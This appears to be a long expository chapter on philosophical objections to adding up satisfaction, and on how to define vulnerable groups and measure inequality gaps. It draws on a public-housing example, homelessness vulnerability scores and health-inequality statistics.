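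Some utilitarians think it is a mistake to dislike unequal satisfaction. They argue that we are so used to goods benefiting us less the more we have that we expect the same of satisfaction. But a point of satisfaction is, by definition, worth a point to the person who gains it, whatever level they start from.

Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, tested this idea in two studies. Participants judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were, and they responded less to changes at the top of the scale than at the bottom. They also rated how good each individual outcome would be, as a measure of utility, and then judged distributions described in these ratings instead of dollars or years. The ratings already allowed for diminishing returns, so a utilitarian would have counted every point equally, but participants gave less weight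 to points at the top, to the same degree as they had with dollars and years. In one experiment they were also cautious about gambles over utility, as people are about gambles over money.

Greene and Baron conclude that people apply a sensible rule of thumb too broadly, and that this may explain a classic objection to utilitarianism. Their results also fit a moral explanation, since participants may have understood the ratings and thought that gains to badly off people matter more. The gambles look like better evidence of a mistake, because a gamble over one's own outcomes raises no question of fairness between people. But someone who rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis may reasonably be cautious about such gambles. The experiments show that people don't treat all points of utility alike, but they don't show that people are wrong to do so.

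MacAskill and his co-authors try to avoid confusion by restating their example in money. In the equal society, 1,000 people get $13,500 each. In the unequal one, 500 people get $10,000 and 500 get $50,000. They no longer find it obvious that the equal society is better. However, their figures seem to favor the unequal society. A well-being of 45 lies 25/60 of the way from 20 to 80. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, the equivalent income between $10,000 and $50,000 is about $19,600. Giving everyone in the equal society that income makes the choice much closer.

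### Utility monsters

The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an extreme case of differences between people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "utility monster" gains far more satisfaction from other people's sacrifices than they lose. He argued that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, replied in 1984 that we can't really imagine such a being. To outweigh billions of people in misery, its life would have to be millions of times better than any life we know. But a monster only has to gain more from each extra unit than other people do, and it can do that without being happier than they are. Suppose nine people get a satisfaction of √x from x units, and a tenth gets 10√x. The total is highest when each person's share is proportional to the square of their multiplier, so the tenth person gets 100 units for every one that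 goes to each of the others, or about 92% of everything. If we subtracted 1,000 points from the tenth person's satisfaction, they would be the most miserable of the ten and would still get 92%.

Ordinary differences between people can have a similar, weaker effect. Suppose two tenants each get √x of satisfaction a year from x pounds of improvements to their flats, and the improvements last as long as they live there. One tenant will stay for 40 years and the other for 10. Total satisfaction over the whole period is highest when the office spends 16 times as much on the first tenant's flat. An older tenant could lose out badly in this way, even though both tenants get the same satisfaction each year from the same spending.

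Baron argues that policy makers can usually ignore the problem of utility monsters, because they don't know who the monsters are. If some people are a hundred times more sensitive than others, but everyone is equally likely to be one of them, the best guess is to treat everyone as typical. This argument works well for a vaccination programme or a national tax rate, but it doesn't help when the evaluator can tell the groups apart, as with age or disability.

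Claims that some groups feel more than others have a poor record. Venkatesh recalls that the late-nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth thought classes of people differed in this way, and used the idea to justify the privileges of men and the well-born. Many evaluators avoid the issue by using one formula for everybody. This excludes prejudices like Edgeworth's, but it also leaves out the extra costs of a tenant who needs a wheelchair.

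### Losses to one person and gains to another

People often put up with something unpleasant now for a larger benefit later, as when they go to the dentist. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, and so fail to "take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick agreed, arguing that society isn't a being that can suffer now and benefit later. If the office makes Tom worse off to help Maria, Tom has lost something and nobody has made it up to him. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

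The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* finds the argument incomplete. A utilitarian can hold, without thinking of society as a giant person, that it makes sense to accept a smaller loss for a larger gain, whoever bears the loss. A trip to the dentist is then the special case that involves only one person. To rule this out, Rawls and Nozick have to maintain that gains can make up for losses only within a single life. Nozick also has to claim that someone who imposes a loss on one person to benefit others wrongs that person. Even if no sum of gains could justify asking Tom to give up a point, it wouldn't follow that taking the point from him violates his rights.

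A rule that everyone who loses must be compensated is also hard to defend. *Separateness of Persons*, a chapter from the same textbook as *The Equality Objection*, points out that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need accepts uncompensated losses. Rawls's own theory often requires the wealthy to bear such losses.

The objection also concerns how we should think about the people involved. In the chapter's example, Connie finds two poisoned people and has enough antidote for one. She notices that the total is the same whichever of them she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Something is wrong with her attitude, and in *Value Receptacles* the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a utilitarian can agree. On his version of the theory, each person's welfare is a separate good, like the paintings in a collection.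 An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret the loss. In the same way, Connie should feel torn between the two people.

Chappell's answer shows that utilitarians don't have to see people as interchangeable containers of satisfaction. But it doesn't change any ranking, because the total is the same whether or not anyone regrets a loss.

The objection can apply in both directions. In the move from A to B, eight tenants each lose a point without compensation. If the office stays with A, two vulnerable tenants each go without three points, also without compensation. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that respect for separate persons is compatible with adding, provided that gains to the worse-off count for more. The objection is most serious when the same people bear a heavy and permanent loss,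 as when a council demolishes an estate to make way for a road. It is weaker when a repairs budget favours one building this year and another the next, because most tenants' losses are made up for over time.

### Many small benefits against one large loss

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man called Jones, who has an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a football match. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast. Suppose the pain would lower Jones's satisfaction by 8 points, and the interruption would lower each viewer's by a hundredth of a point. If more than 800 people are watching, total satisfaction is higher when the station leaves Jones in pain. Most people think the station should help him however many people are watching.

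John Taurek went further in his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?* In his example, one person needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. He argued that each person can lose only their own life, so five deaths are not five times as bad for anyone as one death.

Few philosophers accept this. If none of the six knew who needed the whole supply, a policy of saving the five would give each of them a five-in-six chance of survival, while tossing a coin would give each only a one-in-two chance. Taurek could answer that they do know by the time the choice arises. But his view also implies tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or a million. Scanlon, too, wanted to compare people's objections one at a time, and struggled to explain why numbers matter. Zhang (2024) reports in *Individualist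 Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon later described his treatment of the problem as the least satisfactory part of his book.

Parfit thought we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, so his pain deserves extra weight. But enough viewers can still outweigh him. If Jones's points count a hundred times as much, leaving him in pain still gives the higher total once there are more than 80,000 viewers.

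Parfit also had a powerful argument for adding up small benefits. Suppose giving one person an extra year of life is always better than giving any number of others an extra minute each. Now make that choice once for each person in a community of just over a million. Everyone gains one year, but if we had chosen the minutes each time, everyone would have gained over a million minutes, which is nearly two years. A rule that seems humane in a single case leaves everyone worse off when people follow it repeatedly. Someone could keep the rule for one-off choices, but would then have to explain why a minute is worth less when we give it out only once.

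Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, accepts that relief from enough headaches could outweigh a life. He notes that we already make such trades, since we reject a lower speed limit for convenience even though it would save lives.

#### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers want to add up benefits in some cases and not in others. Liao and Lim (2024) give two examples in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*. We should save a young woman's life rather than prevent liver spots, however many people would get them. But we should prevent people from losing both legs rather than save one life if enough people would lose them. Philosophers call a theory that fits both judgements limited aggregation.

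The best-known version comes from Voorhoeve. As Tomlin sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*, the evaluator proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Measure the strength of each person's claim to help. It is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
2. Leave out any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
3. Choose the option with the largest sum of the remaining claims, weighted by their strength.

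Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak to count by asking what people would owe a stranger. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar gives the example of a headache. You would have a duty to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches give no one a claim against the stranger, even if a million people would have them. You would have no duty to give up your legs, so the claims of people who would lose their legs do count.

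The rule has some strange consequences. Suppose it requires us to save ten people from severe impairment instead of one person from death, and that mild impairment is serious enough to count against severe impairment but not against death. Then the same number of people facing mild impairment join each group. Those who join the dying person count, because the worst harm on the other side is severe impairment, but those who join the ten don't, because the worst harm on the other side is death. If enough people join, the rule requires us to save the dying person's group instead, although both groups have grown by the same number of people facing the same harm.

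Norcross found that such a rule can also produce cyclic preferences. It can favour saving ten people from severe impairment over saving one from death, saving a hundred from mild impairment over saving the ten, and saving the one over saving the hundred, so an evaluator can't use it to rank all three options.

Liao and Lim avoid this by drawing a fixed line. Harms above it, such as death, paralysis or the loss of a limb, threaten what anyone needs to live a good life. Liver spots and hangovers fall below it. Enough harms above the line can outweigh any other harm, but no number of harms below it can outweigh one above it. This removes the circles, because whether a harm counts against a death no longer depends on the other options. The drawback is that small differences near the line matter enormously. Liao and Lim place a very bad case of flu above the line, so enough of those cases would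 outweigh a death, but no number of slightly milder illnesses below the line could outweigh one such case.

Risk makes all of these theories harder to apply. Suppose the housing office manages 10,000 flats and can afford either fire doors, which would prevent about one death, or better lighting for everyone. If the office considers each tenant's 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the fire doors offer each tenant a tiny benefit, and the lighting may be the better choice. If it considers the one tenant who will probably die, no amount of lighting seems enough to outweigh that death. Lazar, who sympathises with limited aggregation, accepts that we must be able to take small risks for trivial reasons, such as driving to the shops for popcorn, but he recognises that enough such trips are sure to kill someone.

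An evaluator should report, alongside the total, the largest loss that any one person would suffer. In the choice between A and B, this figure would show that nobody's satisfaction changes by more than three points, so the tenants' claims are close enough in size to be added under most theories. In triage or decisions about fire safety, it would show when a large total consists of very small gains.

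### Rights and past conduct

Nozick's book opens with the claim that people have rights, and that there are things nobody may do to them. He regards rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a good outcome. Suppose the office could evict Tom, who has kept to his lease, and replace him with someone who would enjoy the flat two points more. The total may be higher even after the evaluator counts Tom's loss. On Nozick's view, the office would still have no right to evict him.

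Nozick also thinks that the justice of a distribution depends on its history. A table of satisfaction scores would not show it if the office had promised Maria a flat in writing and then given it to someone else, or if Tom had got his flat by lying about his income.

Utilitarians reply that the past matters because of its effects on the future. As Baron explains, breaking an agreement sets a precedent for other people to break theirs, and punishing someone for lying may deter others from lying. Baron also discusses the philosopher R. M. Hare's argument that following rules can produce a higher total than trying to maximise the total in each case. A teacher who refuses every request for an extension will turn down some students who deserve one, but might make more mistakes by trying to pick out the deserving students.

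The same could be true of the housing office. Suppose officers may break a promise whenever they expect a gain. They are right six times out of ten, gaining one point each time, and wrong the other four, losing three points each time. Ten broken promises then produce six points of gains and twelve of losses, so officers who never break promises end up with a higher total than officers who try to maximise it.

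This gives the office a reason to keep its promises, but arguably the wrong one, because it depends on how often officers make mistakes rather than on what they owe Maria. If an officer could be sure of gaining a point by breaking a promise in secret, the argument would give no reason to keep it. Hare can answer that people who believe they are in that position are usually wrong.

The utilitarian reply relies on future effects, such as a loss of trust in the office, that this year's ratings of flats don't include. In practice, then, the evaluator's total covers less than the total that utilitarians defend. A sensible procedure is to rule out options that break the law, a promise or a tenancy agreement before adding up the ratings, or at least to report such breaches separately.

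Few people would accept Nozick's theory in full, because it also opposes redistributive taxes, and without them most public housing could not exist. But a weaker version of his objection applies to any evaluation of evictions, compulsory purchase or changes to a waiting list, and in medicine to any decision to treat people without their consent. It matters much less when the office is letting new flats that nobody has a claim to yet.

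### More people or better lives

In the earlier example, twenty tenants who average 5 have a higher total than ten who average 7, but a lower average. If the office is choosing between twenty small flats and ten large ones, the two measures rank the plans differently only because the evaluator has left out the ten households that the large flats can't accommodate. If those households would average 2 without a home, the plan for large flats has a total of 70 + 20 = 90 and an average of 4.5 across all twenty households. The small flats, with a total of 100 and an average of 5, are then better on both measures.

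The conflict is real when a policy changes how many people ever live. On a scale where 0 marks a life no better than not existing, a trillion people with a satisfaction of 1 have a higher total (1,000 billion) than 10 billion people with a satisfaction of 80 (800 billion). However good a population's lives are, some larger population with lives barely worth living has a higher total. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He compared the larger population to another utility monster, one whose advantage comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of a single life.

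Using the average avoids this result but creates other problems. Suppose ten people have a satisfaction of 7. Adding ten more people with a satisfaction of 4 lowers the average to 5.5, although the newcomers are glad to be alive and nobody else has lost anything. Adding instead one person with a satisfaction of −5, in a life worse than no life at all, lowers the average only to about 5.9. Judged by the average, adding one miserable person is therefore better than adding ten fairly satisfied ones. The average also rises when badly off people leave the population. Without the two vulnerable tenants, the average in allocation A would rise from 7 to 8, while the total would fall from 70 to 64.

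Some utilitarians accept the repugnant conclusion, arguing that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable and that the conclusion seems less repugnant if the zero point is set at a reasonably decent life. Others count only the satisfaction above some higher level, which makes the huge population less attractive. On this view, however, adding a person whose life is worth living but falls below that level makes things worse.

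Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that adding up satisfaction can go wrong even within a single life. Most of us would not swap eighty excellent years for a hundred thousand years that were barely better than nothing, although the longer life could easily have the higher total. If Temkin is right, the separateness of persons can't fully explain what is wrong with the total, because the same problem appears when there is only one person.

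A housing office can avoid these puzzles by listing everyone affected, including unsuccessful applicants, and using the same list for every option. Evaluators of climate or family planning policies can't use a fixed list, because these policies affect who will be born.

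## Defining the vulnerable group and calculating the gap

The gap between groups partly shows how satisfaction is distributed, which the total does not. But the evaluator's choice of groups and of the formula for the gap can change the result as much as the policy does.

### Why compare groups at all

An evaluator can assess inequality without defining groups, by measuring how much the ten tenants' ratings vary. Economists usually measure income inequality this way. Their best-known measure, the Gini coefficient, shows how far a population is from an equal division, in which any 20% of people would receive 20% of the income. Public health researchers more often compare social groups, such as manual workers and professionals. Both call their subject "inequality", and *Social justice, epidemiology and health inequalities* argues that researchers in the two fields need to clarify their terms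 before they can talk to each other.

The two approaches can give opposite results for the same country. The Black report, which a British government working group published in 1980, found that differences in death rates between social classes in England and Wales had grown steadily from 1955 to 1972. As *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* recounts, Le Grand and Rabin then measured how much individual lifespans varied, regardless of class, and concluded that inequality had fallen over the same period.

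Both findings can be true. In allocation D, the vulnerable tenants rate their homes 2 and 10, an average of 6, and the other eight rate theirs 7, so the gap is −1. If both vulnerable tenants moved to homes they rate 5, the gap would widen to −2, but the ten ratings would range from 5 to 7 instead of from 2 to 10.

In 1999 Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk proposed in the WHO's *Bulletin* that researchers should measure health inequality among individuals, without sorting them by class, income or race. They wanted to be able to compare countries. Class and ethnic categories differ between countries, but every country has some people who live long and some who die young. Researchers who measure this way also don't have to guess in advance which groups matter.

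Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000), in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, objected that measuring how much lifespans vary leaves out what makes health inequality a matter of justice. Some people die young through bad luck, and others because they are poor. The measure counts both deaths the same way, so it doesn't show a health ministry whom to help. *Inequalities in health* adds that comparing groups connects present differences to their history. Slavery and segregation help explain the health gap between Black and White Americans, and the history of caste helps explain health gaps in India.

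The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a similar argument in 2001. Ranking individuals from worst off to best off shows that some have less, but not why. If disabled people as a group repeatedly end up in worse homes, we have reason to look for a cause in building standards, letting rules or the job market. Young thought that we need to find such causes to judge whether an inequality is unjust, and that we start looking for them by comparing groups.

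Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, accepts that individuals are what ultimately matters, but thinks evaluators still need groups. Relations between groups, such as what employers expect of women, affect people far into the future, including some not yet born. Nobody can list those people and add up their losses, but we can say whether women's position has improved or worsened. The objection to using groups is that only individuals suffer, and a group lumps together people with very different lives. A comfortable member of a disadvantaged group, for example, may have no complaint.

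Lyon also imagines a society where people with surnames from A to M happen to be richer than people with surnames from N to Z. Some people in the second group may be badly off, but their surnames have nothing to do with why, so a policy for that group would make little sense. A gap between groups is more informative when group membership helps to explain it.

The WHO has used both approaches. Amri, Jessiman-Perreault and colleagues (2021), in *Scoping review of the World Health Organization's underlying equity discourses*, reviewed 23 publications about what the organisation means by equity and concluded that its views were ambiguous and contradictory. An evaluator can use either approach, depending on the question. The office needs to compare groups to find out whether the letting rules put disabled applicants at a disadvantage, but it should look at individual ratings to find out how badly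 the scheme treats any individual.

#### Does inequality between groups feel worse?

Another argument for reporting group gaps, that people resent them more than other inequalities, had only limited support in one set of experiments. Studies comparing countries have linked conflict more strongly to inequality between ethnic groups than to inequality between individuals, and a stronger sense of injustice could explain the link. *Do Group-Based Inequalities Feel More Unjust?* (Leipziger, Aarslew and Christensen, 2026, *Public Opinion Quarterly*) tested this explanation with members of disadvantaged groups, 1,600 in India, 1,600 in South Africa and 3,000 in the United States. The experiments used priming, in which researchers draw people's attention to one idea or another before asking for their views. They produced only limited evidence that inequality between groups seemed more unfair, or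 provoked stronger feelings of injustice, than inequality between individuals.

Other results fit the idea that people's feelings about a gap don't depend only on its size. Sakstrup and Bartusevičius (2024), in *Group-Based Injustice, but Not Group-Based Economic Inequality, Predicts Political Violence*, studied 18 African countries and found that people's sense of injustice towards their group predicted violence, but economic inequality between groups did not. Walker, Tepper and Gilovich (2021), in *People are more tolerant of inequality*, report that people accept inequality more readily when a description mentions individuals at the top rather than groups.

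These experiments weaken the argument that a gap should be reported because the public will mind it more. They don't affect Braveman's and Young's arguments that group differences help to identify injustice whether or not anybody feels it. The women in Andhra Pradesh showed that people can live with a serious deprivation for years without anger.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Many official definitions list characteristics. Papers for a State of Oregon (2018) meeting define health disparities as differences that harm people who systematically face greater obstacles to health because of their race, religion, income, gender, age, disability, sexual orientation, location or any other characteristic historically linked to discrimination or exclusion. The definition usefully gives a reason for including each characteristic. But the full list covers a very large part of the population, so an evaluator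 who used all of it might have hardly anybody left to compare the vulnerable group with.

Florencia Luna, an Argentine bioethicist, has a deeper objection to lists. In a 2009 article she argued that vulnerability comes in layers and isn't a fixed label for a type of person. Being a woman doesn't by itself make someone vulnerable. A woman in a country that restricts reproductive rights has a layer of vulnerability, and if she is also poor she has another, because she can't pay to get around the restrictions as a richer woman might. Luna later suggested dealing first with the layers that set off other harms.

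On Luna's view, a tenant's vulnerability depends on the situation as well as the tenant. A wheelchair user in an adapted ground-floor flat may face no more housing risk than her neighbours, but she becomes vulnerable if the office moves her to the third floor of a building with an unreliable lift. This approach describes people better than a label does, but calculating a gap requires classifying each tenant as vulnerable or not. One compromise is to count the layers that matter for housing, such as a low income, a disability or a recent eviction, then report average satisfaction for tenants with none, one, and two or more. The evaluator can still calculate a single gap, and a reader can see whether satisfaction falls as the number of layers increases.

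#### Cut-offs

An income cut-off is simpler, and evaluators often use the poorest fifth. Hosseinpoor, Bergen and colleagues (2014), in *Equity-Oriented Monitoring in the Context of Universal Health Coverage*, warn that a wider group can hide the people who are worst off. For example, an average for the poorest 40% hides the difference if the poorest 20% have much less access to health care than the next 20%. The paper recommends dividing the population into fifths.

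How broadly to define the vulnerable group depends on who is deprived. Hosseinpoor and colleagues compared countries by the share of births with a skilled health worker present. In Viet Nam a small part of the population was far behind the rest, so the poorest fifth was a sensible choice of vulnerable group. In Bangladesh deprivation extended well beyond the poorest 40%, so comparing the poorest fifth with everyone else would have put many deprived women in the comparison group.

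The gap can depend heavily on who is classified as vulnerable. In Allocation A, the gap is −5. If the office reclassifies one of the tenants who rate their homes 8 as vulnerable, the vulnerable average becomes (3 + 3 + 8)/3, or about 4.7, and the gap shrinks to about −3.3. Reclassifying a second such tenant shrinks it to −2.5.

Moving the boundary can even raise the averages of both groups. Suppose one of the eight other tenants in A rates his home 5 instead of 8, so the eight average about 7.6. If the office raises its income limit and he joins the vulnerable group, the remaining seven average 8 and the vulnerable average rises from 3 to about 3.7. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian's joke that migrants raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to.

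People can also leave the vulnerable group because a policy works. Suppose the office helps one of the two vulnerable tenants in A find a home she rates 8, and the new address lets her take a job that lifts her above the income limit. At the next survey, she counts among the others. The one remaining vulnerable tenant still gives a 3, the others average 8, and the gap is still −5. If the office had kept her in her original group, the vulnerable average would be 5.5 and the gap −2.5. An evaluator should therefore fix each person's group before the policy begins, and publish the rule before seeing any ratings.

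#### Vulnerability scores

Many agencies in the United States have ranked homeless people using the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). The score is based on a brief interview that covers topics including health, drug use, hospital visits and time spent homeless. A single adult can score up to 17. The guidance reserves permanent housing with support services for people who score 8 or more.

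In 2019 Catriona Wilkey and colleagues at C4 Innovations, a consultancy, analysed scores from places in Oregon, Virginia and Washington State. People of colour scored lower on average than White people, so fewer of them were recommended for permanent housing. Race predicted the results on 11 of the interview's 16 subscales, and most of these covered problems that White respondents were more likely to report. This may be partly because the interview relies on people telling a stranger about drug use or mental illness, which some have more reason to fear than others. Answers to a question about hospital visits also depend on how easily a person can get care.

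Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT in 2020 with a statistical model called the Allegheny Housing Assessment. It uses county records to predict serious harm to a homeless person, such as a jail booking or a psychiatric hospital stay. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) found that the VI-SPDAT had tended to score White clients higher than Black clients, and that White clients had received housing at a higher rate. The new scores had a similar distribution across racial groups, and staff decisions followed them more closely. But the racial difference in who received housing did not shrink. The researchers attributed this partly to a survey that staff still used for people whose county records were poor, and to eligibility factors such as long-term homelessness and military service.

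So a county can replace a skewed score and still have a skewed allocation, because other rules decide who gets a home. An evaluator who wants to know about racial fairness should compare the outcomes of racial groups directly. If the evaluator instead uses the score to define the vulnerable group, the vulnerable people it misses go into the comparison group. Suppose a score identifies only one of the two vulnerable tenants in allocation A. The other, who also rates her home 3, lowers the comparison group's average to about 7.4, so the gap looks like −4.4 instead of −5. Misclassifying a satisfied tenant as vulnerable also shrank the gap. When the true gap is large, classification errors usually make it look smaller.

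A predictive score is a generalisation, just as a label is, although it can seem more respectful because each person gets their own number. Maria's score, for example, is based on what happened to other people with similar records. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) makes this point about rules that require an algorithm to treat similar individuals alike. Like comparisons between groups, these rules don't assess people purely on their own qualities and circumstances.

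### Totals and averages

After defining the groups, the evaluator has to choose a formula for the gap. Subtracting the other group's total satisfaction from the vulnerable group's seems to fit with using total satisfaction to measure welfare, and the public housing simulation SRAP-Agent does this. In allocation A, the vulnerable tenants' ratings add up to 6 and the others' to 64, so the difference is −58. The table also includes an allocation in which every tenant rates their home 6.

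| Allocation | Vulnerable group's total | Other group's total | Difference of group totals | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 64 | −58 | −5 |
| B | 12 | 56 | −44 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 32 | −26 | −1 |
| D | 12 | 56 | −44 | −1 |
| All ten at 6 | 12 | 48 | −36 | 0 |

If a gap closer to zero means more fairness, C is the fairest of the five, with the vulnerable tenants rating their homes 3 and the others rating theirs 4. The perfectly equal option, where everyone rates their home 6, comes second, with a gap ten points further from zero.

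The number is misleading because the groups have different sizes. Write m for the others' average and G for the gap, with v vulnerable people out of n. The difference of group totals is then

v(m + G) − (n − v)m = vG − (n − 2v)m

For the ten tenants this is 2G − 6m. The first term reflects the gap. The second does not measure fairness, because it depends on how satisfied the others are and how many more of them there are. In allocation A, 2G is −10 and −6m is −48, so more than four-fifths of the −58 comes from group size. Raising both vulnerable tenants' satisfaction by a point brings the difference 2 points closer to zero, while lowering the other eight tenants' by a point brings it 8 points closer, so anyone trying to get the number to zero has a strong incentive to level down.

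The difference of totals also changes with the population. If a third vulnerable tenant joins allocation A and rates his home 3, the difference improves from −58 to −55, although one more person now lives badly. If the vulnerable group were the majority, the bias would reverse. With eight vulnerable tenants and two others, all at 6, the difference would be +36, even though both groups are equally satisfied. The second term disappears only when the groups are the same size, and the difference of totals then equals the gap multiplied by the number of people in each group.

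Group totals have one good use, which is to show how much of the city's total satisfaction comes from vulnerable tenants. A housing office can report this share if it prints their share of the population next to it. In A, vulnerable tenants are 20% of the tenants and have 6/70, or about 9%, of the satisfaction.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The gap is an absolute measure, the difference between the two groups' average ratings, whereas a relative measure divides one average by the other. The two can move in opposite directions. If a programme raises the vulnerable group's average from 2 to 3.5 and the others' from 4 to 6, the gap widens from 2 to 2.5, but the vulnerable group's average rises from 50% to about 58% of the others'.

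| | Vulnerable average | Others' average | Gap | Ratio of satisfaction | Ratio of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| After | 3.5 | 6 | −2.5 | 0.58 | 1.63 |

The gap has grown by half a point, so by that measure the programme made things less equal. But the vulnerable group's satisfaction has risen from half of the others' to 58% of it, so the ratio has improved. The final column shows each group's dissatisfaction, which is its distance from a perfect 10. The vulnerable group's dissatisfaction has gone from a third higher than the others' to over 60% higher, so by this ratio inequality has risen.

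Whether a country looks among the most unequal in health can depend on whether the gap between rich and poor is measured as a difference or a ratio. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) ranked 43 low- and middle-income countries both ways for each of four outcomes: deaths of children under five, childhood immunisation, care during pregnancy and skilled help at birth. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical, was 0.97 for care in pregnancy and 0.85 for immunisation, but only 0.39 for child deaths and 0.32 for help at birth.

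Ratios also depend on whether researchers count successes or failures. In Brazil, poor women were over 20 times as likely as rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but rich women were only 1.38 times as likely as poor women to have one. Both ratios would hold if, for example, 98.7% of rich women and 71.5% of poor women had a skilled attendant. The absolute difference would be 27 percentage points with either measure.

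#### Ceilings

Houweling and colleagues also showed that overall coverage limits how large the gap between groups can be. If half of a population is poor and 90% of everyone has had a vaccine, the lowest possible coverage among the poor is 80%, with the rich at 100%. The difference can't exceed 20 points and the ratio can't exceed 1.25, so low inequality at high coverage is partly arithmetic. Very low coverage also limits the difference. In Bangladesh, only 8% of births had skilled help, and the difference between rich and poor was 17 points, against 48 points in India. The difference was smaller in Bangladesh because so few births had skilled help, not because care was shared more fairly.

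Because satisfaction ratings also have a ceiling, a scheme with a high total will tend to have a small gap, even if its designers gave no thought to fairness. If the ten tenants have a total of 95 out of a possible 100, the worst possible gap is −2.5, which occurs when the vulnerable tenants average 7.5 and the others are all at 10.

Ceilings don't fully explain why ratios tended to be higher where coverage was lower, because the pattern also held in the range where no ceiling applied. In *Variations in relative health inequalities*, Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano (2009) found a similar pattern in Europe. Across age groups in ten populations, the ratio of death rates between less and more educated people tended to be larger where death rates were lower, with a correlation of about −0.4. But these are only tendencies, and a government can't dismiss a widening ratio as inevitable. Among the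 43 countries, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had fairly low child mortality and almost no relative difference between rich and poor.

Comparisons are safest between places with similar overall levels. Malawi and Peru both had skilled help at about 55% of births, but the gap between rich and poor was 23 percentage points in Malawi and 60 in Peru. Because overall coverage was about the same, Malawi's smaller gap can't be explained by coverage being closer to the 100% ceiling.

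#### How the choice affects readers

Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, showed 40 students at McGill University the death rates of two populations before and after a fictional health programme. In some scenarios the difference between the populations' death rates shrank while the ratio grew. From the death rates alone, about a third of the students said inequality had increased and nearly 60% said it had decreased. The researchers then gave half the students an extra graph of the difference and the other half an extra graph of the ratio, while everyone could still see the death rates. Among those who saw the ratio, 70% now said inequality had increased, against 25% of those who saw the difference.

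The sample was small, and the students had no stake in the answer. But other work also suggests that how a number is expressed affects people's judgments. In *Communication matters* (2023), respondents' fairness ratings fell more steeply as wealth inequality rose when the scenarios gave amounts than when they gave percentages or multiples.

Hosseinpoor and colleagues recommend reporting an absolute measure, a relative measure and the overall average together. This is good advice for health coverage, where zero means that nobody received care. A ratio of satisfaction ratings is harder to defend because it depends on where the scale starts, so the housing office would do better to report the gap and the two group averages, from which readers can calculate a ratio if they want one.

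### The sign of the gap and the comparison group

An unsigned gap shows the distance between two groups, and a signed gap also shows which one is behind. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor (2022), in the WHO review *Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, judge inequality by the size of the difference, whatever its sign. That works when everyone knows which group is worse off. But if a housing reform moves the gap from −1 to +1, the unsigned gap stays at 1 and doesn't show that the groups have changed places.

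The choice between signed and unsigned gaps matters more when gaps are averaged. If the gap is −2 in one district and +2 in another, the average signed gap is 0, which could be mistaken for fairness in both districts, while the average unsigned gap is 2. The evaluator should list the districts separately, or at least report both averages.

The evaluator also has to decide what a positive gap means for fairness. If a higher signed gap always counts as better, the office should prefer +3 to 0 and keep favouring the vulnerable group even after it has overtaken everyone else. If only the distance from zero counts, +3 is as bad as −3. Someone who thinks society owes vulnerable people extra, perhaps because their lives are harder in ways the ratings don't cover, might accept a small positive gap. Someone else might count only negative gaps as a problem. The formula doesn't determine which view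 is right, so the evaluator should state the chosen view in the report.

The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. The vulnerable tenants in A are five points behind the other tenants but only four points behind the average of all ten, which is 7, because that average includes their own low ratings. The bigger the vulnerable group, the more comparing with the overall average understates the gap.

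*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* (Harper, Ruder and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with four people whose health scores are 10, 8, 4 and 2. A policy changes the scores to 9, 9, 4 and 2. Measured against the healthiest person, the other three people's shortfalls shrink from 2, 6 and 8 to 0, 5 and 7, so inequality falls. Measured against the average, which stays at 6, the distances add up to 12 both before and after, so inequality is unchanged. If we treat the person with a 10 as an outlier and measure from the second healthiest person instead, the two sickest people end up further behind, even though their own scores haven't changed.

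The housing office can compare vulnerable tenants with the best-off group to see what it could achieve for everybody, or with all other tenants to see whether vulnerable tenants are served about as well as tenants usually are. Comparing them with all other tenants is usually better, because a handful of tenants in exceptional flats would be an odd standard.

### Inequality within groups

Allocations B and D have the same total and the same gap, but one vulnerable tenant in D rates her home 2. To detect this, an evaluator can measure how much all the ratings vary and work out how much of that variation lies between the groups. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If p is the vulnerable group's share of the population and G the gap, then

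variance = p(1 − p)G² + average variance inside the groups

where the final average weights each group by its size. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor list the between-group part among the standard measures of health inequality.

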